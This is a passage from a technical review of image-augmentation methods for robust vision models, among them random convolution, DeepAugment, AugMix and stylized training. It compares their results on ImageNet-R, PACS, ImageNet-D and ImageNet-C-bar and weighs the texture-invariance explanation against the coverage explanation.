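First, the program picks a filter width $k$ of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels and fills the filter with random numbers. Each colour channel of the new image is a weighted sum over a small square of the old one. For output channel $c$ at position $p$,

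$$x'_c(p) = \sum_{d=1}^{3}\sum_{q} w_{c,d}(q)\,x_d(p+q), \qquad w_{c,d}(q) \sim N\!\left(0, \tfrac{1}{3k^2}\right)$$

where $d$ runs over red, green and blue and $q$ over the $k^2$ positions in the square. The variance shrinks as the filter grows, so wide filters don't produce much stronger images than narrow ones. The program draws a new filter for each batch of photographs.

The filter's width determines which details survive. A filter one pixel wide changes only the colours, so every wrinkle in an elephant's skin stays in place. A filter seven pixels wide mixes 49 neighbouring pixels, which scrambles the wrinkles but barely moves the outline of an elephant that fills the picture. The effect depends on the filter's width relative to the object. Choi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization*, found that wider filters sharply reduced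 accuracy on digit images 32 pixels wide, but not on images 224 pixels wide.

The program then either keeps some batches unaltered or blends each filtered image with its original:

$$x'' = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)x', \qquad \alpha \sim U(0,1)$$

Blending softens the distortion. It also leaves some of the original texture in the image, so texture remains partly useful for predicting the class.

Finally, the network classifies three differently altered versions of each photograph. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are its predictions and $\bar p$ is their average, the loss is

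$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(p_1, y) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the consistency penalty from StyleAug, apart from a constant factor.

The consistency penalty adds little to the accuracy gained from random filters. When Choi and colleagues trained on digits, random filters alone raised average accuracy on new kinds of digits from 52.00% to 73.74%. Adding the penalty raised it to 74.84% but made each training step almost three times as long.

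In their own version of the method, adding unaltered images to the altered ones in training made little difference on unfamiliar domains, where accuracy rose from 68.10% to 68.88%. It did help on the familiar domain, raising accuracy from 94.66% to 95.51%.

### Gains on sketches without any art

As noted earlier, AlexNet improved about as much on ImageNet-Sketch with random filters as with Stylized-ImageNet. Random filters contain no information about how people paint or draw, so the gain does not require examples of art.

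Results on PACS, a smaller benchmark, show where random filters help. PACS has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, including dogs, guitars and houses, in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Choi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three of the domains and tested it on the fourth. "Progressive" is their own version of random convolution.

| Training | Art (%) | Cartoons (%) | Photographs (%) | Sketches (%) |
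|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.54 | 80.06 | 95.80 | 68.40 |
| Random convolution | 80.15 | 78.04 | 93.65 | 77.88 |
| Progressive | 83.15 | 81.07 | 96.24 | 76.71 |

The original method gained more than 9 points on sketches and lost between 1 and 2.5 points on everything else. ResNet-50 similarly gained 8 points on sketches, with small losses elsewhere. Texture invariance would produce this pattern. Sketches have almost no colour or texture, so a network that depends on them benefits most there from learning to ignore them, whereas the yellow of a cartoon giraffe is still a useful clue. If the network had become much better at recognising shape, its results on art and cartoons should have improved too, although the distorted shapes in cartoons may have limited the gain there.

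When sketches were the test set, the network trained on real art and cartoons as well as photographs, so these results don't show what random filters achieve without any renditions. The same team also trained networks only on photographs, and the table gives the average accuracy of those runs on art, cartoons and sketches.

| Training on photographs only | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.31 |
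| Converted to grey | 58.96 |
| Colour jitter | 59.27 |
| RandAugment | 62.09 |
| Random convolution | 62.46 |
| Progressive | 62.89 |

Random convolution added about six points. Colour jitter, which doesn't alter texture, added nearly half as much. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard operations such as rotation and contrast changes, came within half a point of random convolution.

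Choi and colleagues also list a score of 49.07% for a rival method that combines artistic style transfer with geometric warping. That score comes from the rival method's own paper and is lower than the 56.31% that Choi and colleagues' untreated network achieved, so the two setups must have differed in other ways. The 13-point gap between random filters and the rival method is therefore not a reliable measure of how random filters compare with paintings.

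### Do the filters draw outlines?

One could still argue that the filters only cover new styles, because some filtered photographs look like pencil drawings or patches of nearly flat colour.

The filter distribution gives an estimate of how often the filters produce something like a drawing. Take an evenly grey area, with pixel values centred on zero. The filter multiplies its value by the sum of the $3k^2$ weights for each output channel. That sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of $3k^2 \times 1/(3k^2) = 1$, whatever the width. To turn a photograph into something like a line drawing, the filter has to make even areas nearly vanish while edges remain. If "nearly vanish" means shrinking to less than a tenth of the original value, this happens in about 8% of draws for one channel, but all three channels have to do it together:

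$$P(|S| < 0.1)^3 \approx 0.08^3 \approx \frac{1}{2000}$$

With a looser limit of one fifth, the figure is about 1 in 250. Both figures are overestimates, because a filter one pixel wide can't isolate edges and because areas of several colours would all have to vanish at once. Images that look clearly like line drawings must therefore be rare. Milder cases, in which a filter weakens a surface and strengthens the outline around it, are much more common, and the calculation doesn't rule out a network learning from them.

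Efthymiadis and Tolias (2022) produced line drawings on purpose. In *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches*, they converted photographs into thin black-and-white edge maps, varied the edge detector's settings at random, and trained on the maps instead of the photographs. The method is designed to cover the sketch style, and it shows that turning a photograph into a convincing sketch takes far more processing than a single random filter performs.

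The reply about flat colour is stronger, because a filter one pixel wide changes only colour, and the results for colour jitter and grey images show that changing colour already helps with renditions. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats random convolution as a way to change an image's colours. It compares random convolution with overlaying unrelated photographs, in software agents that learn simulated control tasks from images. Random convolution worked better when the test scenes had unfamiliar colours, and the overlay worked better when a video played in the background. Each augmentation helped most with the kind of change it had introduced in training, as we would expect if augmentation works by coverage.

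Digits are a useful check because here the training images are the ones that look like drawings. Choi and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black, and tested it on other kinds of digits. Random filters raised accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, from 32.52% to 61.66%. Making the images more like line drawings can't explain this, since they were already little more than strokes on a blank background. The filters may instead have covered some of the range of contrasts and surfaces in the photographs. Colour jitter, which can do little to black-and-white images, raised the four-dataset average by less than two points.

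### Later versions

The progressive method of Choi and colleagues replaces one wide filter with a filter three pixels wide, applied one to ten times in a row. Ten passes can carry information across 21 pixels, but nearby pixels have the most influence, so the object's form survives better than under a single wide filter. The method must reuse the same filter at every pass. Using a new filter each time gave an average accuracy of 66.47% on PACS after training on one domain, lower than the 67.50% of ordinary random convolution. The full method, which also bends the image slightly and varies its contrast, reached 68.88%.

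That is a modest improvement, and RandAugment reached 68.31% on the same test. The progressive method is more clearly ahead on digits, with 81.35% against 74.84% for the original and 66.44% for RandAugment. On PACS, its main advantage is removing the losses on art, cartoons and photographs. It doesn't improve on the original method's sketch results, which were already the main success.

Progressive random convolution also works better for street scenes. For models trained on images from Grand Theft Auto V, ordinary random convolution raised the average segmentation score on four other datasets from 29.91 to 30.80, while the best progressive version raised it to 36.64. That version leaves out the bending, which moves the borders of objects away from their labels.

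Medical researchers have adopted stacked random filters for scans. *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization and Joint Training from Multiple Source Domains* (2025) uses them in heart segmentation to remove features specific to one source of images while keeping anatomical shape. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) passes each scan through four random layers, with filters one or three voxels wide. It then blends the result with the original scan and rescales it to the original's overall strength. Both uses depend on the same assumption as the work on sketches, that the filters change the surface but keep the outline. Neither paper tests this assumption on renditions.

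Some researchers now aim explicitly for coverage, without using artwork. In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) collected 76 augmentations in ten groups to cover as many variations as possible. They used them mainly to choose between trained networks, and if a network had trained on some of the groups, they judged it on the others. On average, the chosen networks achieved over 98% of the accuracy possible if the choice had been made with the test images themselves. Performance on altered photographs can thus predict which networks will cope with unfamiliar domains, even when the networks haven't trained on those alterations. This could be because the networks tolerate changed surfaces in general, or because some of the 76 augmentations happen to resemble the test domains.

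*Dealing with the Evil Twins* (Cho and Chunara, 2025) improves how a network learns from augmented images without changing the augmentation. Cho and Chunara argue that very different augmentations of one image pull the network's weights in opposite directions, so learning from one makes the network forget another. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on digits rotated by 45 degrees and then on the same digits rotated 45 degrees the other way, and accuracy on the first set fell to 25.2%. To reduce this forgetting, they compare the weights at intervals with an earlier copy of the network and average the 80% that have changed most with their earlier values. They trained on the photographs in PACS with RandAugment and tested on the other three domains.

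| Training on photographs only | Art (%) | Cartoons (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.43 | 42.74 | 42.02 |
| RandAugment | 49.05 | 41.77 | 57.52 |
| RandAugment with weight averaging | 56.95 | 47.99 | 70.20 |

Like random convolution, RandAugment alone gives a large gain on sketches but losses on art and cartoons. One of its operations reduces the number of colours, but none extracts outlines, so this pattern doesn't depend on filters that happen to draw edges.

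Weight averaging then adds almost 13 points on sketches with the same augmentation. Resemblance between training and test images can't explain this gain, because neither set changed. Yet Cho and Chunara give the coverage account, describing augmentation as a way to generate samples closer to the target data. Some of the gain may be a general benefit of averaging weights, which would also fit the smaller gains on art and cartoons. Either way, how much a network gains from altered photographs depends heavily on how it learns from them, which a measure of their resemblance to the test images wouldn't capture.

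## DeepAugment and the ImageNet-R results

DeepAugment deliberately damages a neural network, then uses it to alter photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the method in the same paper as ImageNet-R and compared it with style transfer, AugMix and several other ways of training a ResNet-50. Only some of these techniques borrow from art, so the comparison helps us judge whether augmentation only covers new styles.

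### Distorting photographs with a damaged network

DeepAugment needs a network that turns one image into another. The team chose CAE, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and EDSR, which enlarges a picture and sharpens it. In normal use, both return a picture much like the one they received. The program interferes with this in four steps:

1. Load the network's original weights and distort them with a random selection of operations, such as setting weights to zero, reversing their signs or transposing filters.
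2. Pass a photograph through the network and distort the signal at several layers on the way, for instance by reversing its sign in random places.
3. Save the output under the photograph's original label.
4. Take the next photograph, going back to step 1 with a probability of 5% and otherwise going to step 2 with the same distorted weights.

One set of distorted weights is therefore used for about 20 photographs on average, while the distortions of the signal change with each photograph. Doing this with both networks produces two distorted copies of the training set, and the classifier trains on these and the originals. The team did not choose the operations carefully. Objects usually stay recognisable, presumably because each part of the output still depends mostly on the same part of the input, but their colours and surfaces change far more than under cropping or rotation.

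CAE and EDSR might pass on something they have learned about images, as Jackson and colleagues suspected of style transfer. A variant called Noise2Net makes this unlikely, because it uses an untrained network with random weights. The photograph $x$ goes through four blocks, and each block computes

$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon f_\Theta(x)$$

where $f_\Theta$ is a small stack of random filters and $\varepsilon$, a random number between 0.375 and 0.75, sets the strength. Each block adds a distortion to its input instead of replacing it, so much of the original photograph gets through. Noise2Net brought the error on ImageNet-R to 57.6%, compared with 58.5% for CAE alone, 60.3% for EDSR alone and 57.8% for the two together. Using all three brought it to 56.0%. Whatever helps the classifier, it does not depend on the distorting network having learned anything.

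AugMix is simpler and uses no neural network or artwork. It puts a photograph through short random chains of standard operations, such as shifting it, reducing the number of tones or inverting the brightest areas, and blends the results.

### Errors and gaps on ImageNet-R

The table gives errors on ordinary photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes and on the ImageNet-R renditions. The gap is the difference between the two errors. Every model except the last is a ResNet-50.

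| Training | Ordinary photographs (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Pretraining on the larger ImageNet (21K) | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
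| Ordinary, with a ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |

Adversarial training has the smallest gap but also the highest error on renditions. It triples the error on ordinary photographs, to 25.1%, so the network has less accuracy to lose. A network that guessed at random on both sets would have no gap, so a small gap is an improvement only if the error on renditions also falls.

AugMix, style transfer and DeepAugment score within about a point of one another on ImageNet-R. Only style transfer uses paintings, but it does not clearly beat the best technique without them, which was also true in Qiu and colleagues' comparison. This counts against the idea that style augmentation helps only by covering new styles.

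AugMix alone lowers the error on renditions by 5.0 points and DeepAugment alone by 6.1. Together they lower it by 10.7, close to the sum of 11.1. If each had fully taught the network the same thing, combining them would have added little. Perhaps they help with different renditions, or each teaches the network to ignore only some surface changes. Both explanations are compatible with texture invariance and with coverage of more styles.

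### The case for texture bias

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the table that artificial changes to photographs can prepare a network for a real distribution shift. They also see it as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, the idea that networks lack robustness because they rely on texture. Ordinary networks do badly on renditions, whose textures differ from those of photographs, and training that distorts texture recovers some of the accuracy.

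The argument relies on accuracy, without a separate test of what the network uses to recognise objects. Basart (2021), one of the team, writes in a caption in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that ImageNet-R "emphasizes shape over texture". This describes the images fairly, but a network could also do better on them by using parts of an object's outline.

Experiments with filtered photographs suggest that DeepAugment and AugMix do more than move a network from texture to shape. Gavrikov and Keuper removed either the fine detail or the coarse structure from ImageNet photographs and tested their 48 networks on the results. The network trained with both augmentations was the most accurate when only coarse structure remained. It also recognised some photographs reduced to fine detail that most other networks got wrong and that people would probably not recognise. It apparently became better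 at using whatever information was available. However, fine detail includes thin edges as well as texture, so this does not prove that the network still relies on texture. Accuracy on the fine-detail images was also low, averaging 9% even for the best network.

### How much of the gain is robustness?

The ResNet-152 in the last row of the table does about as well on renditions as a ResNet-50 trained with style transfer, just by having more layers. Better networks tend to make fewer mistakes on every test, so a gain on renditions may have nothing to do with style. Effective robustness, defined earlier, corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy on renditions that we would expect from a network's results on ordinary photographs.

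Taori and colleagues derive the prediction from 78 standard networks, all trained on ImageNet without any technique for improving robustness. They convert accuracies to log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, because the relation between the two test sets is then close to a straight line. If $x$ is the accuracy on ordinary photographs and $\beta(x)$ the predicted accuracy on the shifted set, then

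$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = m\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$$

where $m$ and $b$ come from fitting the line to the standard networks.

A small version of the calculation uses the five standard networks for which Hendrycks and colleagues give both errors: three ResNets and two ResNeXts, a related design. The fitted line has $m \approx 1.10$ and $b \approx -3.26$. For a network that gets 92.0% of ordinary photographs right, the line predicts about 36% on ImageNet-R. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix got 46.8%, so its effective robustness is nearly 11 points. Taori and colleagues, who fitted their line to many more networks, found 10.2 points for this network and 11.2 for a ResNeXt-101 trained the same way. Better accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore explains almost none of the gain.

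On the small version of the line, style transfer has an effective robustness of about 8 points, DeepAugment alone about 4 and AugMix less than 2. This ranking supports the coverage explanation more than the raw errors do, because it puts style transfer, which uses paintings, first. But five closely related networks can't determine the line precisely, and most of style transfer's lead comes from its lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

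Effective robustness can also flatter a poor network. The line predicts only about 11% on ImageNet-R for the adversarially trained network in the table, which got 31.4%, so its effective robustness would be about 20 points. (This stretches the line far beyond the networks used to fit it.) Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness:

$$\tau = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

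Here $f$ is the untreated network, $f'$ is the treated one and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test set. A useful technique should score above zero on both effective and relative robustness. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix has a relative robustness of 10.7 points, compared with −4.7 for the adversarially trained network. But another network, which combined adversarial training with layers that remove noise from the internal signal, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

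DeepAugment with AugMix had a similar effect on ImageNet-Sketch. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the combination raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches by 8.5 points and lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.35. The sketch accuracy predicted from its accuracy on photographs can hardly have changed, so nearly all of the 8.5 points also count as a gain in effective robustness.

The teams of Taori and Hendrycks drew opposite conclusions about artificial changes, but their results are largely consistent. Taori and colleagues confirm the gain on renditions but find no effective robustness from DeepAugment on two photographic datasets, ImageNetV2 (the rebuilt validation set of Recht and colleagues) and ObjectNet (everyday objects in a variety of scenes). The teams disagree largely about whether to expect a technique that helps with one natural shift to help with others.

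### Where the gains stop

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the techniques on real blur, using 1,000 photographs they collected by searching Flickr for ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". DeepAugment with AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's average error on the simulated blurs of ImageNet-C from 65% to 45%. It lowered error on the real blurry photographs by about a third as much, from 58.7% to 51.7%.

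The augmentations helped with renditions, but they barely change accuracy on unusually hard photographs. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 2.2% on it, one trained with style transfer scores 2.0%, and one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 3.9%. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet raises the score to 11.4%, although it reduces the error on renditions by only 1.1 points.

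Two other datasets vary the conditions of a photograph but not its texture. One of them, StreetView StoreFronts, has pictures of businesses in 20 categories, such as bakery, bank and pharmacy. The networks were trained on 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Changing the year or the camera made little difference, but the error roughly doubled on pictures from France.

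In DeepFashion Remixed, a model must identify which items of clothing a picture shows. In the training pictures, the clothes appear at medium size, partly hidden and seen from the side or back, without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these conditions. The table gives errors for the storefronts, where lower is better, and mean average precision for the clothes, where higher is better.

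| Training | Storefronts, familiar conditions | Storefronts, France | Clothes, familiar conditions | Clothes, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 56.7 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 57.4 | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 59.3 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 59.1 | 79.7 | 56.3 |

Style transfer and DeepAugment made the networks worse at recognising storefronts, both in France and in the region where the training images were taken. AugMix helped slightly in both places. French shops differ in architecture and design, and none of the augmentations imitates those differences. The writing on the signs may matter too, since a network can learn to recognise a word such as "bakery" without learning "boulangerie".

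On clothing images, every augmentation raised the score under changed conditions by a point or two, but raised it at least as much under familiar conditions, so the gap never shrank. Random Erasure deletes rectangles from the training pictures, so it should help with heavily hidden clothes. It raised the score on them from 41.2 to 42.6, but style transfer, which hides nothing, raised it to 43.2. This is slight evidence against the view that augmentations help only by covering the test conditions, although style transfer also gained more under familiar conditions.

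Generated images provide another negative result. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *ImageNet-D* with Stable Diffusion, a text-to image model, to show objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. They kept only images that an ordinary ResNet-50 and three CLIP models all misclassified, and people checked that the object was recognisable. The final set has 4,835 images from 113 ImageNet classes.

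| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-D accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.22 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 8.81 |
| AugMix | 8.75 |
| DeepAugment | 9.37 |

None of the three augmentations helped, even though DeepAugment lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by more than 11 points in the same comparison. This is weaker evidence against texture invariance than it looks, because about 78% of the images vary the background and not the object's surface, and style augmentation doesn't train a network to recognize familiar objects in unusual settings. The scores cover the whole set, so they could hide a modest gain on the 22% with unusual textures or materials. Selecting images that several good models misclassify also pushes every score towards zero and leaves little room for differences.

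Zhang and colleagues added generated images that the four models had classified correctly to the training set of a ResNet-18. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.86%, whereas further training with additional ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. The generated images came from the same generator as ImageNet-D and had the same kinds of backgrounds and materials. Some of the benefit carried over to the real photographs in ObjectNet, where accuracy rose by 4.61 points with the generated images and 3.27 points with the extra ImageNet photographs.

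### Which account predicts this pattern?

These results are hardest to explain if augmentation teaches shape. Objects in ObjectNet and ImageNet-D keep their shape, so a network that had become much better at recognising shape should have improved at least a little on both. The evidence is not conclusive, because a network could learn to recognise a chair by its usual outline and still fail when the chair lies on its side.

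Texture invariance fits the results better because it predicts gains on renditions and none on the storefronts and clothes, whose textures are the same in training and testing. It also explains why AugMix, style transfer and DeepAugment get similar results on ImageNet-R by different means, provided each makes texture less reliable in training. Results on ImageNet-D could count against it only if separate scores for the unusual textures and materials also showed no gain.

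Coverage explains the failures at least as well. None of the augmentations produces French shops, hidden clothes or objects in strange places, and the ResNet-18 improved sharply once its training set contained images like those in ImageNet-D. The gains on renditions are harder for coverage to explain. Distorted photographs may happen to resemble renditions, but Hendrycks and colleagues didn't measure the resemblance, and the technique that uses real painting styles had no advantage in raw accuracy.

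Coverage of new styles also has difficulty explaining the results of mild adversarial training. In one series of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, the changes to the training photographs were too small for people to notice, so the images looked no more like drawings or toys than before. As the changes grew from zero to a still modest size, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.81% to 73.17%, while accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 35.76% to 38.94%. This gain of about three points is small compared with DeepAugment's, but resemblance to renditions is unlikely to have caused it. The gain is easier to explain if the training made the network less dependent on fragile details of texture.

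### Scores in 2026

The DeepAugment results are now mainly of historical interest, because models trained on images from the web recognise almost all of ImageNet-R. The web-trained models in the table are SigLIP2 and PE-Core, both tested in *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Like CLIP, they learned from captioned images rather than ImageNet's labels, and they name an object by matching its picture to written class names.

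| Model | Training images | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | ImageNet only | 75.80 | 46.79 | 32.62 |
| EVT-L | ImageNet only | – | 56.9 | – |
| PE-Core-L | Web | 83.56 | 95.31 | 73.47 |
| SigLIP2-So400M | Web | 83.81 | 95.78 | 75.99 |

EVT-L is a vision transformer from *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026). Its 56.9% is ten points better than the augmented ResNet-50, but slightly below the 57.8% that Taori and colleagues recorded in 2020 for a network trained on ImageNet with a form of adversarial training. EVT-L was not designed for renditions, so its score is not the limit of what training on ImageNet alone can achieve. But it shows that six years of progress in network design have not solved the problem by themselves.

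The web-trained models have error rates below 5% on ImageNet-R. Sketches remain harder, partly because ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes. ImageNet has the same classes, so scores on the two can be compared directly. SigLIP2 scores about 8 points lower on sketches than on photographs, whereas the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 43 points lower.

The web-trained models are also more than ten times the size of a ResNet-50, but size explains only a small part of the difference. A ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has more than three times as many weights as a ResNet-50, but its error on ImageNet-R was still 47.9%, about twice the same network's error after the Instagram pretraining described earlier.

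## ImageNet-C-bar: whether gains depend on similarity to the test images

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether augmentation works by making training images resemble the test images. They devised a way to measure this resemblance for degraded photographs. They then built a new test set, ImageNet-C-bar (written ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$), from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, to see how much of the benefit of augmentation remained.

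### Better on blur without training on blur

Mintun and colleagues doubted that keeping the test corruptions out of training is enough to make ImageNet-C a fair test. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each network, they used one type of simple alteration, such as a shift or a change of colour, and overlaid altered copies of each photograph as in AugMix. They then tested all the networks on motion blur, which they had not used in training.

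Networks trained with geometric changes did much better on the blurred images than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better. When a camera moves during the exposure, it records many slightly displaced images on top of one another, which causes motion blur. Overlaying a photograph with shifted copies of itself looks much the same, so the training set contained images fairly similar to motion blur even though blur was not deliberately added.

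### Distance to the nearest augmentation

To measure this kind of resemblance, the team compared the effects of alterations on a network's internal response. They took a network trained without the augmentations under study and read the activity $\hat f(x)$ of its last hidden layer for a photograph $x$. An alteration $t$, whether an augmentation or a corruption, gets the coordinates

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

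which record how far and in what direction it moves the response, averaged over many photographs. Two alterations are similar if they move it in about the same way, even if their programs have nothing in common.

The minimal sample distance is the distance from the average test corruption to the nearest of the sampled augmentations. If $A$ is the set of sampled augmentations and $c$ runs over versions of one corruption, then

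$$d_{\min} = \min_{a \in A}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

Suppose the feature space has two dimensions, the average corruption lies at (4, 0), and the three sampled augmentations lie at (0, 3), (3.5, 0.5) and (−2, 1). Their distances from the corruption are 5, 0.71 and 6.08, so the minimal sample distance is 0.71. The mean of the augmentations is (0.5, 1.5), which is 3.81 from the corruption. If the last augmentation moves to (−8, 1), the distance to the mean grows to 5.70, but the minimal sample distance is still 0.71 because the closest augmentation has not moved.

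Mintun and colleagues expected the distance from a corruption to the nearest augmented sample, the minimal sample distance, to predict errors better than the distance to the mean augmentation, because networks can learn from rare examples. They tested this by training on a mixture of images with motion blur and images with impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over a picture. As they reduced the share of noisy images, the distance between the mean augmentation and impulse noise grew steadily, but the minimal sample distance and the error on impulse noise both stayed low until almost no training images contained the noise. Distance to the mean also understates the benefit of varied augmentation, because a scheme that prepares a network for many different corruptions has its mean far from most of them.

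### A test with 512 augmentation schemes

The main test used nine simple image operations, five geometric and four that change colours. Every selection from the nine gives $2^9 = 512$ augmentation schemes. The team trained a network with each scheme, measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C (the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C), and used 100,000 sampled augmentations to calculate the minimal sample distance.

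The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Brightness already varies a lot between ordinary photographs, and the team suspects that the feature space represents it poorly. Measuring the features with a different network gave similar results.

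The effect of adding an operation to a scheme depended on the corruption. Solarization, which inverts the brightest areas, brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur, while horizontal shifts brought it closer to motion blur and did little for impulse noise. This suggests that schemes with more operations don't have smaller distances and lower errors simply because they are more varied.

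A smaller experiment controlled similarity directly. The team drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix, sorted them by their distance to the test corruptions, and trained networks on selections from the list. Training on about 100 of the nearest alterations beat training on all of AugMix, but only by about one percentage point. Training on the most distant ones did about five points worse. Some of that loss may have another cause, since alterations far from every corruption could also be unusually destructive. Still, all the alterations came from the same program, so the difference is hard to explain by variety alone.

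### Choosing unfamiliar corruptions

If the gains on ImageNet-C come from similarity to its images, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To find such corruptions, the team adapted 30 image filters and noise patterns from the web, including warps, blurs and colour distortions. They assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten, each about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network, and measured how far each candidate was from its closest match in ImageNet-C. The ten corruptions that added most to this distance became ImageNet-C-bar. They include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric waves, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise. The team fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed, so they didn't choose corruptions to make a particular method perform badly.

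The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 as plain percentages, not divided by AlexNet's errors as in the usual ImageNet-C score. The last two columns give the improvement over ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain, old set | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet together | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
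| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

(AutoAugment uses combinations of standard operations that a search procedure found to work well. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image.)

Every network trained with augmentation had a higher error on the new set, although the ordinary network's error was slightly lower there. Five robust models that don't depend mainly on augmentation showed no such pattern, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder for good networks. The five models' errors ranged from 3.4 points lower on the new set to 1.1 points higher.

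DeepAugment kept more than half of its gain, Stylized-ImageNet a third and Patch Gaussian an eighth. This counts against a strict version of the coverage explanation, in which an augmentation helps only with corruptions it imitates. But DeepAugment's gain varied widely between corruptions. It lowered the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 50.9% and on blue noise sample from 68.6% to 41.7%, and these two corruptions account for more than four-fifths of its improvement. On the checkerboard, its error was higher than that of ordinary training (53.9% compared with 49.4%).

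The blue noise sample corruption may not be unfamiliar. Mintun and colleagues note that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that its large measured distance may be a failure of their method. Excluding it lowers DeepAugment's gain to 4.4 points on the remaining nine corruptions, and Stylized-ImageNet's to 0.6.

### Stylized images and the value of breadth

Mintun and colleagues say that their similarity measure does not cover Stylized-ImageNet. Photographs repainted in the style of a landscape do not resemble any of the corruptions in ImageNet-C or ImageNet-C-bar, so similarity does not explain why stylized training helped on ImageNet-C or why it helped less on ImageNet-C-bar. They suggest that stylization mainly changes texture and therefore helps most with corruptions that add fine detail, which are less common in ImageNet-C-bar.

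The individual scores are consistent with this. Stylized training clearly helped with blue noise sample, single-frequency noise and concentric waves, helped slightly with one other corruption, and raised the error on the remaining six. A network that has learned to ignore fine texture could also ignore fine noise, even if its training images contained nothing similar. That would be a form of texture invariance limited by the scale of the detail, not by its resemblance to a painting.

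The table also shows an advantage for breadth. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically equal on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is more than four points better on the new set. Patch Gaussian adds only noise, whereas AugMix combines many operations. Mintun and colleagues argue that broad augmentation is more likely to produce something close to a corruption nobody anticipated. It also sacrifices little, because similar augmentations still help when they are rare. On this view, a network can cope with unfamiliar images partly because its training covered a very wide range of images, and not because it learned a general rule about what to ignore. The difference matters only for images outside that range.

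### Later tests on corruptions

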